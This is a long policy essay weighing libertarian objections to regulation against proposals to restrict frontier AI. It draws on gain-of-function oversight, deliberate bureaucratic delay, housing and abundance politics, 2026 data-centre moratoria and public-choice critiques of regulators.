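Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican senator from Kentucky, wants a new federal agency to oversee gain-of-function research. He and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) in March 2025. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. The board would review proposed federal funding for experiments that might make certain pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and for other research on them that people could easily misuse. The bill lists these pathogens, including Ebola, plague and most forms of influenza A, and the board could add more by majority vote. According to a summary by LegisTrack, agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval.

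Senator Rand Paul argued that the Covid pandemic had revealed grave failures of oversight (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul Reintroduces Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). A Senate committee approved his Risky Research Review Act by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 and sent it to the full Senate that September. Like Paul, Redfield and Moffit (*Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, 2026) want an independent commission, rather than NIH, to make the final decision on risky grants. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that usually favours less regulation.

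A libertarian has good reasons to support such a board. COGR, an association of research institutions, notes that NIH pays for most of the research the 2024 policy covered. An official who has promoted a field for years may be reluctant to decide that its experiments are too dangerous, so it makes sense to give that decision to someone else. The bill also controls how the government spends taxpayers' money, and would not require a private company to get a licence for research it pays for itself.

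That makes Paul a weaker precedent for AI exceptionalism than he first appears. His bill shows that someone suspicious of government can support prior review of dangerous research, and even a new agency to do it. But he might not let that agency stop private citizens from spending their own money, as a frontier AI licence would.

The board might also have the faults that libertarians expect of agencies. In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) said an earlier version of the bill was still "deeply flawed" after Paul's revisions, with negative features that outweighed the improvements. They had warned that the original could slow life sciences research. The board's members would also have the drug regulator's bias towards refusal. Paul may accept that bias for a few dangerous experiments, but the board could add pathogens and whole categories of research by majority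 vote, which could gradually extend the bias to other work.

The Trump administration, which has relaxed nuclear licensing and dismantled the previous administration's AI rules, has made a similar exception by ending funding for research that it considers too dangerous at any level of benefit. The exception doesn't extend to AI. The new policy lets federally funded scientists design novel organisms on a computer if no country, institution or person of concern is involved, and applies the funding ban only when they plan to make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor research that combines AI and biology instead of refusing to fund it, although the administration warned in 2025 that AI could help criminals make pathogens. Treating design and production differently is reasonable if the danger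 begins in the laboratory, but exceptionalists would object to the same division for AI because they think the trained model itself may be dangerous.

### What the record suggests about AI

Gain-of-function research should be easier to restrict than frontier AI. Because the government funds so much of it, a president could suspend the work without new legislation or taking anything from a private owner. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so refusing grants would hardly slow it. A ban on funding gain-of-function research would also sacrifice a narrower range of benefits, since it would stop some experiments within one part of biology, whereas a halt to frontier AI could delay useful tools in medicine, engineering and most other fields. A person could therefore consistently support the funding ban and oppose the AI halt, unless the risk from AI is large enough to outweigh these differences.

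AI may be easier to supervise in other respects. Every institution with federal life sciences funding has to check all its life sciences research, and the government relies largely on scientists to identify their own dangerous projects. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the certifications that a project is harmless. By contrast, one participant in the online debate guessed that fewer than twenty Western companies could attempt an advanced AI project if each project cost more than $1 billion. Inspectors could find those companies' data centres far more easily than one unusual experiment among thousands of ordinary ones, though they would still have to learn what the chips were running.

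Funding restrictions can also move research elsewhere without stopping it. When the federal government refused to fund some stem-cell research, California funded it instead. Another participant claimed that the 2014 pause hadn't ended federal support for one prominent virologist. The same participant expected AI developers to escape a ban by calling their systems mere tools. The United States can refuse to fund dangerous experiments abroad, but it can only encourage other governments to stop theirs, and an escaped virus would cross borders as easily as a dangerous AI system.

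The history is discouraging for anyone who needs AI restrictions soon. About fourteen years passed between the H5N1 dispute and the first explicit ban, even though the government controlled much of the research funding and a pandemic killed millions of people in the meantime. One participant attributed such delays to researchers being more committed than the public, because their careers depend on the work and the public rarely thinks about it. AI companies have at least as much to lose and far more money to spend on lobbying. But the 2025 suspension took effect quickly once a president wanted it, so the delay reflects a lack of political will more than an inability to act.

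It is much harder to judge whether the restrictions made anyone safer. Using the illustration's figures, twenty laboratories would have a 98 per cent chance of going a decade without starting a pandemic, so ten such years after a ban would be almost no evidence that the ban had worked. Officials could learn more from reports of leaks and near misses, and the same would be true of AI. They would need developers to report embarrassing incidents, and a rule that punished every admission would give developers a reason not to.

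## Using slow bureaucracy to delay AI on purpose

Some people who worry about AI want its regulators to have the faults that libertarians complain about in other regulators. Drug agencies and zoning boards cause delay, raise costs, prefer caution and add procedure, all of which could help people who want to delay AI.

### The proposals

In 2022 a LessWrong writer who despaired of alignment research proposed what they called the regulatory option, which was to lobby for an FDA for AI and hope it proved as obstructive as the original. The writer argued that mistakes in regulation usually stop productive activity. This is disastrous if a badly worded drug law accidentally bans insulin, but a similar mistake in an AI law would probably just stop more AI research. The law's drafters could therefore accept every politician's request, including contradictory ones, since each new form would take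 time away from building superintelligence. The writer guessed, without giving a calculation, that in at least 5 per cent of possible futures the bureaucracy would grow bloated enough to halt human-level AI indefinitely.

*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, posted on the same forum by a user called Norman Borlaug, described specific procedures. Congress would create a committee on "AI bias and public welfare", and developers would need its approval to deploy almost any state-of-the-art model. Academics would need a review board's permission to publish AI research, and such boards would add requirements after every embarrassment. Campaigners would publicise biased systems and lost jobs to build support.

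In December 2022, Katja Grace made a more careful case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but thought that people who feared AI had dismissed the whole idea too quickly. Most of her suggestions don't involve regulators. For example, researchers could agree on when to pause, or funders could move money to safer projects. On regulation, she argued that officials don't need to understand AI to slow it down, just as breaking a car takes less knowledge than making it run well.

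Grace also listed valuable technologies that caution has held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. By her account, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Critics of the FDA would call that a scandal, but Grace used it as evidence that societies can and do hold back technologies they badly want.

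### Which procedures cause delay

A procedure can use up a developer's money or its time. If an approval cost $20 million in tests and lawyers, for example, a laboratory that spends $20 billion a year would lose 0.1 per cent of its budget, while a safety research group with $10 million a year couldn't afford to apply. The rule would barely slow the large laboratory and would leave it with fewer competitors. The first writer also hoped that discrimination lawsuits would make OpenAI spend a day each week in committee meetings, but a rich company can hire other people to attend those meetings.

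A compulsory wait is harder to avoid by spending money, but its effect depends on when it comes. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to build each model and then waits six months for permission to release it. It can work on the next model while it waits, so customers get each model six months late, but research continues much as before. If the laboratory instead needs permission before training, and can't usefully prepare while it waits, each model takes 18 months, and five models take seven and a half years instead of five. Borlaug's committee would review deployment, so it would do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

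Review boards for academic papers would mainly slow universities, because companies that keep their methods secret have no papers to submit. The boards would also slow the many safety researchers who publish their work. American courts might strike down boards imposed by the government. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that government classification of AI research would be a classic prior restraint on speech. A private university could still require its own staff to submit papers for review.

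### The exchange with Aiyen

The commenter Aiyen strongly advised against the regulatory option. Aiyen thought that the FDA kills far more patients than it saves, and expected an FDA for AI to repeat its errors and make even more, because drug regulators have at least a rough idea of what a safe medicine is, while officials understand AI much less. Aiyen also feared that the agency might end up overseeing a superintelligence that people could control, and that officials who already let patients die for political convenience might then do far worse.

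The original writer agreed that the agency would cause suffering, and that it might, for example, stop a start-up from curing Alzheimer's disease a decade before human-level AI arrived. But the writer thought Aiyen had drawn the wrong lesson from the FDA. Regulators impede production, and whether that harms people depends on what is being produced. If Pfizer were almost certain to develop a pill that would wipe out humanity, everyone would be glad of the FDA's delays. The writer was less worried about official power, because permanent agencies do harm by withholding useful things and don't organise atrocities. The writer also thought that even an AI controlled by a dictator would be better than one nobody controlled.

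The reply about drugs is correct if, as the writer assumed, the chance of survival without delay is near zero. If the risk is instead 10 per cent, a long delay would have to remove most of it for the benefits to outweigh the deaths. The writer also did not answer Aiyen's objection that the rules would obstruct alignment research as soon as researchers tried to build their ideas into real systems. Saying that obstruction is the aim does not answer this objection, because the plan needs alignment research to continue during the delay.

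### Safety research under the same rules

Another reader feared that DeepMind could pay to comply with a law meant to hinder it, while the same law made the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work illegal. An exemption for alignment research might not help if courts read it so narrowly that the agency regulated anyone who ran a program. Someone else replied that governments usually step in when a product could harm its users, and the institute had no product.

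That reply is reasonable for a small group doing theoretical work, but many safety researchers now train models or study the largest ones. A rule that applied only above a high level of training compute would exempt most outside groups but not the safety teams at large laboratories, whose managers might assign them the agency's paperwork because they know the most about testing models. If the paperwork concerned bias or jobs, it would take time from the safety research that the delay was supposed to help.

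Delay helps little unless people use the extra time. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubts that anyone could establish an effective global pause and thinks enforcing one would create too much risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose also predicts that a pause would cause a "winter" in alignment research, in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no new experiments refute them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* answers that safety work takes time at every stage of development, even if AI systems do most of it.

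Researchers may need both more time and capable models to study. If so, the best rule would delay the next generation of models while leaving researchers free to experiment on the current one. A bureaucracy designed to obstruct everything would slow both. Winter and Bullock reject obstruction altogether because they think some measures can reduce the risk without meaningfully slowing progress.

Grace gives reasons to want more time that don't depend on alignment research. Relations between governments may improve, and the public may change its mind quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. She points out that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. But the extra year also gives careless developers more time.

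### Progress that accumulates during a pause

A ban on large training runs might not stop chips from getting cheaper or researchers from finding better methods. Developers could use all these improvements at once when the ban ended. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. *We're not ready* warns that a partial pause like this could lead to much faster progress afterwards than no pause would, and to a more intense international race.

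One commenter offered a rough way to estimate the effect. Suppose that hardware and better methods contribute equally to progress, and that a six-month pause stops only one of them. When it ends, developers immediately make up three months of progress, so dangerous AI arrives three months later than it would have, rather than six. Safety researchers gain six months with today's models but lose three months with the more capable ones that come next. More generally, if a pause stops a share s of progress, it helps when

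value of a month now ÷ value of a month later > 1 − s.

If s is one half, the pause helps when a month now is worth more than half a month later. The formula leaves out any danger from the jump itself, which could be serious if developers were already close to an AI that could take over their research.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports finding no good examples of similar jumps elsewhere. Land speed records came closest, but the burst of progress didn't last. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because AI might be different. A reply on the AI Impacts blog suggests that progress in many other technologies is limited by the pace of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

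A slow agency would have no end date, so delayed models wouldn't all be released at once. But cheaper hardware could cancel much of the delay. If the computing power a laboratory can afford doubles every six months, the laboratory that needs 18 months for each model instead of 12 would use eight times as much computing power for each model as for the last, instead of four times. Its third model, after four and a half years, would use as much as an unregulated laboratory could afford on the same date. The agency would have slowed AI only to the extent that developers need to learn from one model before building the next, and it would have made the step between models larger.

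About a year after the original post, in the discussion of *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, Borlaug called the post emotional and made a proposal that handles this problem better. Borlaug now wanted new systems to pass safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, so that people could understand how they work. If enough people came to accept the danger, governments would eventually add a falling cap on training compute, much like Yudkowsky's.

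### Development abroad

Researchers and investment may go elsewhere if one country slows its AI developers. The writer who proposed using regulation this way thought even a few extra years would be well worth having, and expected other governments to copy American rules. One reader doubted that they would, because the United States never copied Europe's data protection law, though another pointed out that California passed a similar one. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* suggests that American nuclear regulation slowed reactor research around the world. But South Korea kept building reactors and its costs fell, so strict American rules don't always spread.

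Grace questions whether a country that holds back must lose to one that doesn't. In one of her games, each of two players can build AI at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a chance p of a disaster, in which both lose 10 units and nobody takes anything. The average results for the first player are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
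|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is 50 per cent, a player who builds gets −1 if the other holds back and −6 if the other also builds. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. If p is below 45 per cent, both should always build, and if it is above 90 per cent, neither should.

Grace made up these payoffs, and extinction would be far worse than a loss of 10 units. If the loss were 100, a player whose rival held back should also hold back once p exceeded about 8 per cent. But a player whose rival was building should still build unless p exceeded 90 per cent, because in this game the rival has already created the whole risk. A larger loss therefore strengthens the case for an agreement much more than the case for one side slowing down alone. It would also be hard to base an agreement on obstruction whose purpose nobody admitted, since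 a rival government would see a committee on bias and not know it was meant to delay AI.

### Honesty

People often support a law for reasons other than its stated purpose, and this need not be dishonest. Someone who sincerely objects to biased hiring software may also hope that reviewing it will slow AI down. She deceives nobody by campaigning against bias, especially if she admits her other reason when asked. It would be different if she didn't care about bias and mentioned it only to alarm a particular legislator. The regulatory option comes close to this second case, because its author considered worries about jobs and bias a joke compared with extinction, yet wanted to put them in the bill.

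One reader who cared about both problems suggested campaigning on them while playing down how much extinction mattered. Such a campaign could make only true statements, but it would still mislead listeners about its aims. They might support a modest rule on hiring software and later discover that its sponsors had hoped to stop the industry.

Deception would be especially damaging to this group's credibility, because the evidence for existential risk is technical and mostly theoretical, and the public has to take much of it on trust. People who had caught campaigners exaggerating one danger would have good reason to doubt them about a larger one. The plans were also unlikely to stay secret, because both appeared on a public forum. Several readers worried that linking AI safety to one side of American politics would bring a backlash against AI safety as a whole.

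A rule's stated purpose also shapes its effects. An agency created to prevent bias would hire experts on bias, and it might quickly approve a model that was unbiased but dangerous in other ways. Supporters who had wanted the agency to delay AI couldn't easily object without revealing that motive.

Exceptionalists have a further reason to avoid borrowed arguments. Relying on them, or using building permits to block data centres, strengthens the habits of regulation that exceptionalists oppose everywhere else. A reviewer who thought Grace's essay was mostly right and very influential later complained that the arguments winning support for slowing AI were about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation. Those arguments also apply to many technologies that could never cause extinction.

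Openly asking for a halt, as Yudkowsky does, avoids these problems. Voters can judge the real reason, drafters can aim the law at dangerous training runs, and other governments can see what they are being asked to match. Grace also wants people to consider slowing AI directly and openly. An honest campaigner could still ask for slow procedures, such as a two-year review before each large training run, and say that the aim is delay. This would probably attract fewer allies than promising every politician something, but those allies would know what they had agreed to.

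## Building more homes and energy while restricting AI

Many exceptionalists support the YIMBY movement ("yes in my back yard"), which campaigns for permission to build more homes. Some also support the wider abundance agenda, a programme to remove legal obstacles to scientific research and to building homes, energy projects and infrastructure. They see no conflict between this and strict rules for frontier AI. Data centres make the two positions harder to combine, because AI developers need large buildings, a lot of electricity and the same kinds of permit as everyone else.

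### What zoning costs

Zoning rules limit what owners may build on their land. In American cities, they often allow only detached houses, cap building heights or require parking. Many cities also let officials or neighbours block a project that meets every written rule. When more people want to live in a city that builds little, they mostly bid up the price of existing homes.

High housing prices keep workers out of the places where they would produce most. Suppose a nurse earns $70,000 a year and could earn $100,000 in a richer city, but housing there would cost her $35,000 more a year, so she stays where she is. If new building cut that extra cost to $20,000, she would move and be $10,000 better off. But unlike the richer city's homeowners, she can't vote there. Her loss is also about as hard to see as the death of someone whom an undeveloped drug would have saved.

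Hsieh and Moretti (2019) tried to measure this loss for the whole United States in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a paper YIMBYs cited frequently. Using a model of 220 metropolitan areas, they concluded that housing restrictions in highly productive cities had lowered national growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009. They calculated that output in 2009 would have been 3.7 per cent higher if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated housing like the median city.

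Those two figures are inconsistent. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* that the paper contained large miscalculations, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed them. The paper put actual growth at 0.795 per cent a year. Growth 36 per cent faster would be about 1.08 per cent a year, which over 45 years compounds to 14 per cent more output rather than 3.7, so Caplan's correction increased the estimated harm from zoning.

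In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a later comment in the journal that had published the original paper, Greaney (2026) tried to reproduce the 3.7 per cent figure and found that relaxing the rules would instead lower output in the model. He traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. He also found that the results depended on the unit used to count people, so counting workers in thousands instead of millions could change them. After he modified the model to remove this problem, relaxing the rules raised output by roughly 0.04 per cent, about a hundredth of the published amount.

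Hsieh disputes this. He rejected an earlier version of the critique in a referee report, which Caplan published in *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* on Bet On It. *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), published on Market Urbanism, a site that favours fewer restrictions on building, noted that Hsieh's reply addressed the model's structure but not the alleged coding errors.

A rough calculation suggests the true effect could be well above Greaney's figure. If 5 per cent of workers moved to cities where they produced 20 per cent more, national output would rise by 1 per cent. But nobody knows how many would move, or whether newcomers would become as productive as the people already there. Exceptionalists should stop quoting the 36 per cent figure.

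In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips (2023) compared that land with the land where the rules stayed the same. They found strong evidence that the reform increased construction, even after allowing for builders who moved projects from one area to the other. Greenaway-McGrevy separately compared Auckland with a weighted mix of other New Zealand cities and estimated that, six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes were roughly a quarter to a third lower than they would have been without it. Other economists have questioned how much of the building boom the reform caused, since construction was already rising. Even so, Auckland's experience supports the YIMBY case better than a disputed model of national output does.

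### One dial or many

In *The Dial of Progress* (June 2023), Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen had answered warnings about extinction from AI with arguments he found strangely weak for such able people. He guessed that they saw progress as a single dial and thought the public could follow only one message about it, for or against. On this theory, a narrow exception for AI would be best if it were possible, but asking for one turns the whole dial down and produces AI rules that protect established companies without reducing the risk of extinction.

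Covid offers some support for the theory. Many people wanted either more or fewer precautions across the board, whatever the evidence on a particular measure. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting some volunteers while keeping them isolated. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Yet opinion did become more precise as people learned that surfaces mattered little and that being outdoors was much safer. Mowshowitz credits those who kept arguing about details when everyone else had picked a side.

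He argues for judging technologies one by one because their effects don't depend on which side they belong to. A new block of flats and an enhanced virus are both products of progress, but only the virus could start a pandemic. He also expects a more prosperous society to handle AI better, so he proposed a trade in which people who fear AI would work harder for housing, energy and medicine, and people who defend progress in general would stop using bad arguments to dismiss that fear.

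From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* makes the opposing case by listing earlier panics over factory machines, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and it blames the same instinct for damage to medicine, housing and transport. Someone who accepts this history has a reason to allow very few exceptions to a rule against regulation. The rule would protect nothing if it gave way to every sincere fear, and each exception would leave behind officials, lawyers and campaigners who could look for the next one.

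That is a good reason to demand strong evidence for an exception, but societies do keep general rules with narrow exceptions. Most supporters of free speech, for example, accept laws against fraud. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that most people already want governments to control superweapons and don't think of them as "progress". Voters may therefore be more willing to accept an exception for AI if they come to see it as a weapon rather than a medicine, though at present it has features of both.

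Another reader thought the fight for progress in everything except AI was already lost, because building homes or power lines requires agreement from thousands of people who dislike risk, while a few programmers can make progress in software on their own. If so, restricting AI would shut off the only kind of progress still available. Auckland's reform and California's recent housing laws are evidence against this view.

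### People who do both

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote several of those laws. His SB 35, passed in 2017, required cities behind on their housing targets to approve apartment buildings that met written standards. SB 79, passed in 2025, overrides local limits near major public transport stops and allows up to nine storeys beside the busiest ones.

Wiener also wrote California's best-known AI bills. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have required its developer to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the milder disclosure law that Scott Alexander used as a model, and within two weeks he also signed SB 79.

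Like his housing law SB 35, Wiener's AI bills set out duties in writing instead of giving officials a general power to refuse. Neither bill made developers get a permit before training or releasing a model, so Wiener is a weak precedent for anyone who wants licences or a halt. He shows that a politician can work for both homebuilding and AI regulation, but he isn't a libertarian who made an exception for AI. He also wrote a law that makes large companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions.

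Some donors also support both homebuilding and AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began funding YIMBY groups about a decade ago and is among the biggest funders of AI safety. In March 2025 it announced a $120 million fund for abundance and economic growth. That year it also invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, so its support for both causes is better evidence of what one group of donors believes than of how widely the position is shared.

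Mowshowitz has tried to carry out his half of the trade. In 2022 he founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that works mainly against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that allows only American-built ships to carry goods between American ports. Its other interests are housing and federal environmental review.

### The fight over data centres

A person who wants to slow AI could try to block data centers through zoning, environmental review and grid connection approvals. Abundance advocates blame these same tools for the shortage of homes and clean power.

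Local governments began temporarily banning data center construction in 2025. According to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026), St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban in August 2025, and three Indiana counties suspended projects. By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it. Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026) that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

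On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops discretionary environmental permits for one year for data centres using 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, which was on its way to her for signature in early December.

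Texas, which usually welcomes large construction projects, followed on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue to connect to the grid and paused grid approvals until the audit was complete. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that the state faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests. Demand on its main grid reached a record of about 85 gigawatts in 2023, so companies could never have built most of what they had requested. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits too.

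Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency nevertheless resumed its reviews later that month. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 per cent of 465 projects had answered the auditors' questions, but the grid operator wasn't due to report its full findings until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received a permit for a $24 billion project.

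On 3 November, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 cases, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many of the measures capped power use, typically at 25 megawatts. In Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, more than three-quarters of voters supported outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

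Courts have constrained some moratoria. A developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties have no general zoning power. The county dropped its ban two weeks after adopting it, and Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* says the developer then settled for $100,000 in legal fees.

### Would moratoria make AI safer?

Most of these measures concern electricity bills, water and noise, but Senator Bernie Sanders linked such measures to the risk of human extinction. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. When he announced the plan, he warned that people could lose control of superintelligent systems. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June.

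Several people who share Sanders's fear of AI opposed his data center moratorium. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argued that a temporary ban would barely slow AI and could tie AI safety to weak environmental claims and left-wing populism, making better laws harder to pass. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, expects companies to respond to a ban by moving to other states, or abroad if the ban is national. Its newsletter, *AISN #85*, adds that developers can also improve their models with better algorithms, without new data centers.

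Suppose companies are building ten equal data centres and one state blocks two of them. If moving those two elsewhere delays each by six months, the average delay across all ten is 1.2 months. Frontier training may be delayed even less, because the developers with the most money can rent space in the other eight. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point by comparing computing to housing, where restrictions on building raise rents and drive out poor tenants but not rich ones. In computing, the poor tenants would be universities, hospitals and small firms.

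The analysis of zoning therefore implies that local moratoria will work badly as AI policy and will benefit data centres that already have approval. The National Law Review expects these data centres to face less competition and charge higher rates, much as homeowners can charge more in a city that stops building. Unlike local moratoria, a nationwide ban would limit the total supply of American computing power, but some demand would move overseas and companies that already had chips would become more powerful.

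Market advocates object to the moratoria for more familiar reasons. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, complains that Americans want their country to win the AI race but want someone else's town to host the data centres and power lines. This accurately describes much local opposition, but it doesn't rebut exceptionalists who don't want anyone to win that race.

Abundance advocates also have a middle position, which is to approve AI data centres quickly in return for strong security. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on both permitting and AI, proposed special zones on these terms in 2025. An exceptionalist could also ask for access for inspectors or chips that report their location. Governments can also make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they require, which deals with the harm to neighbours without a ban. New York's bill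 includes a separate class of electricity service for large data centres.

Even without moratoria, the two agendas conflict over energy. Faster approval for power plants and transmission lines would help factories and households, but it would also help AI companies expand. Cheaper power alone would make little difference to these companies, since Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that energy was only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. Faster grid connections could matter far more to a company with chips ready to install. If exceptionalists win energy reform but not AI restrictions, they may therefore speed up AI development. They can avoid this by restricting large training runs directly and insisting that those restrictions come before or alongside energy reform.

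### Shared allies

Work on housing could make exceptionalists more credible when they ask for AI rules, since it shows that they don't oppose everything new. But there is little evidence that it persuades the people it should persuade most. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator both opposed SB 1047 despite Wiener's record on housing. Marc Andreessen, the investment firm's co-founder, published an essay in 2020 urging Americans to build more, including homes, but in 2022 he objected to plans for apartments in his own town.

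Both agendas have a stronger link in their need for competent government. A city that wants homes built quickly needs clear standards and enough staff to apply them, and an AI regulator needs people who can judge a developer's tests. Better pay for specialists and faster hiring would help with both. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that even a pause works only if officials use the time to gather and publish data. But the two groups disagree about how governments should use this capacity, since abundance advocates mostly want faster approvals and exceptionalists want some officials to be able to refuse approval.

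Effective altruism, which funds much AI safety work, and progress studies, which overlaps with the abundance agenda, draw on the same small pool of people. Collier and Crawford describe this pool in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* as "California techies crossed with wonky economists". A quarrel over AI can therefore drive donors away from a housing campaign, and one over housing can drive them away from AI safety work.

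The largest group of potential allies on AI has little interest in abundance. After the November elections, the Center for AI Safety reported that a political committee backing candidates who support both AI and data-centre regulation had won all six races it spent money on. It also found that newly elected officials who favour pausing AI development tend to come from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* argues that such a coalition is unlikely to hold, because many local campaigners care mostly about water, which it describes as a greatly exaggerated problem, and may lose interest once they have stopped the project near them.

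Andy Masley, a blogger who checks claims about AI's environmental effects, suggests how exceptionalists might deal with these campaigners. He thinks the backlash is a chance to get many more people thinking about AI, but he refuses to repeat its bad statistics, even to advance AI safety. Refusing will disappoint some allies, but it lets exceptionalists campaign for a power line one week and a limit on training runs the next without having to retract anything.

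## Whether AI rules would fail as other rules do

Even if AI is uniquely dangerous, the government that would write and enforce the rules is the same one whose record on drugs, reactors and housing exceptionalists complain about. Much of this objection comes from public choice theory, the economic study of officials and voters as people who respond to their own incentives. Exceptionalists already accept most of this reasoning, which makes the objection awkward for them.

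### Tabarrok's premises

Maxwell Tabarrok, the blogger who would limit the FDA's mandatory authority to labelling, argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments have poor incentives to deal with the dangers of AI. He means both misuse, in which people do harm with AI, and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human interests on its own.

Tabarrok assumes that a government consists of thousands of people looking after their own careers, not trying to maximise everyone's welfare. Elections constrain them only loosely, and they have short time horizons. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country, and perhaps after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect it, as he thinks they neglect public debt and climate change.

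Another premise is that small, organised groups defeat large, unorganised ones. Suppose a rule costs 300 million people $10 each and brings five companies $400 million each. The public loses $3 billion and the companies gain $2 billion, but nobody would hire a lobbyist to save $10. Each company could spend $100 million on lobbying and still come out $300 million ahead.

Tabarrok concludes that some rules on misuse would be sensible, but many would be costly and protect somebody's income. Misalignment would get little attention, since no organised group gains from preventing it. Governments want AI for their armed forces, so they would keep advancing the most dangerous uses while restricting civilian ones.

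The military premise is the strongest, because a rule that exempts armies and intelligence agencies leaves out some of the developers exceptionalists should fear most. The premise about time horizons is weaker than it looks. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, though having substitutes available made this easier. Many exceptionalists also expect dangerous AI within a few years, when many of today's politicians will still be in office. Legislators have paid some attention to misalignment since Tabarrok wrote. California's SB 53, passed a year later, includes a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks a company must plan for.

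### Cochrane's case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objects to regulating AI before anyone has seen what it does. In an essay quoted at length in the blog post *Cochrane's Law*, he argues that nobody has ever correctly foreseen the social effects of a major technology, from movable type to the internet, and that governments usually wrote good rules after seeing particular problems. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

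The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that governments should pay more attention to steering new technology because it disrupts society in unforeseen ways. Cochrane replies, in the conclusion of his essay reprinted in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that if nobody can foresee the consequences, officials can't either. He also asks who "we" are when someone writes that we must find the proper balance. He would rely on competition, the courts, the press and universities to find problems and fix them.

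Cochrane expects regulation to suffer from "limited information, unintended consequences, and capture." Capture happens when an industry steers its own regulator. He says that when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones, the predicted harm to consumers didn't appear, but it became clear how much the old rules had held back competitors. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI must we act now*, he argues that an AI company may spend $100 billion on a model that rivals overtake within months, so it has a strong incentive to seek rules that keep rivals out. He also predicts that an official who must approve a chatbot will first ask it who won the 2020 election.

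Cochrane's aircraft example supports both sides. Aircraft safety rules grew out of accidents, and they work very well. But two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the regulator had let Boeing do much of the checking itself. So regulatory capture is a danger even in a mature and successful system, although few people would conclude that airliners should fly without certification.

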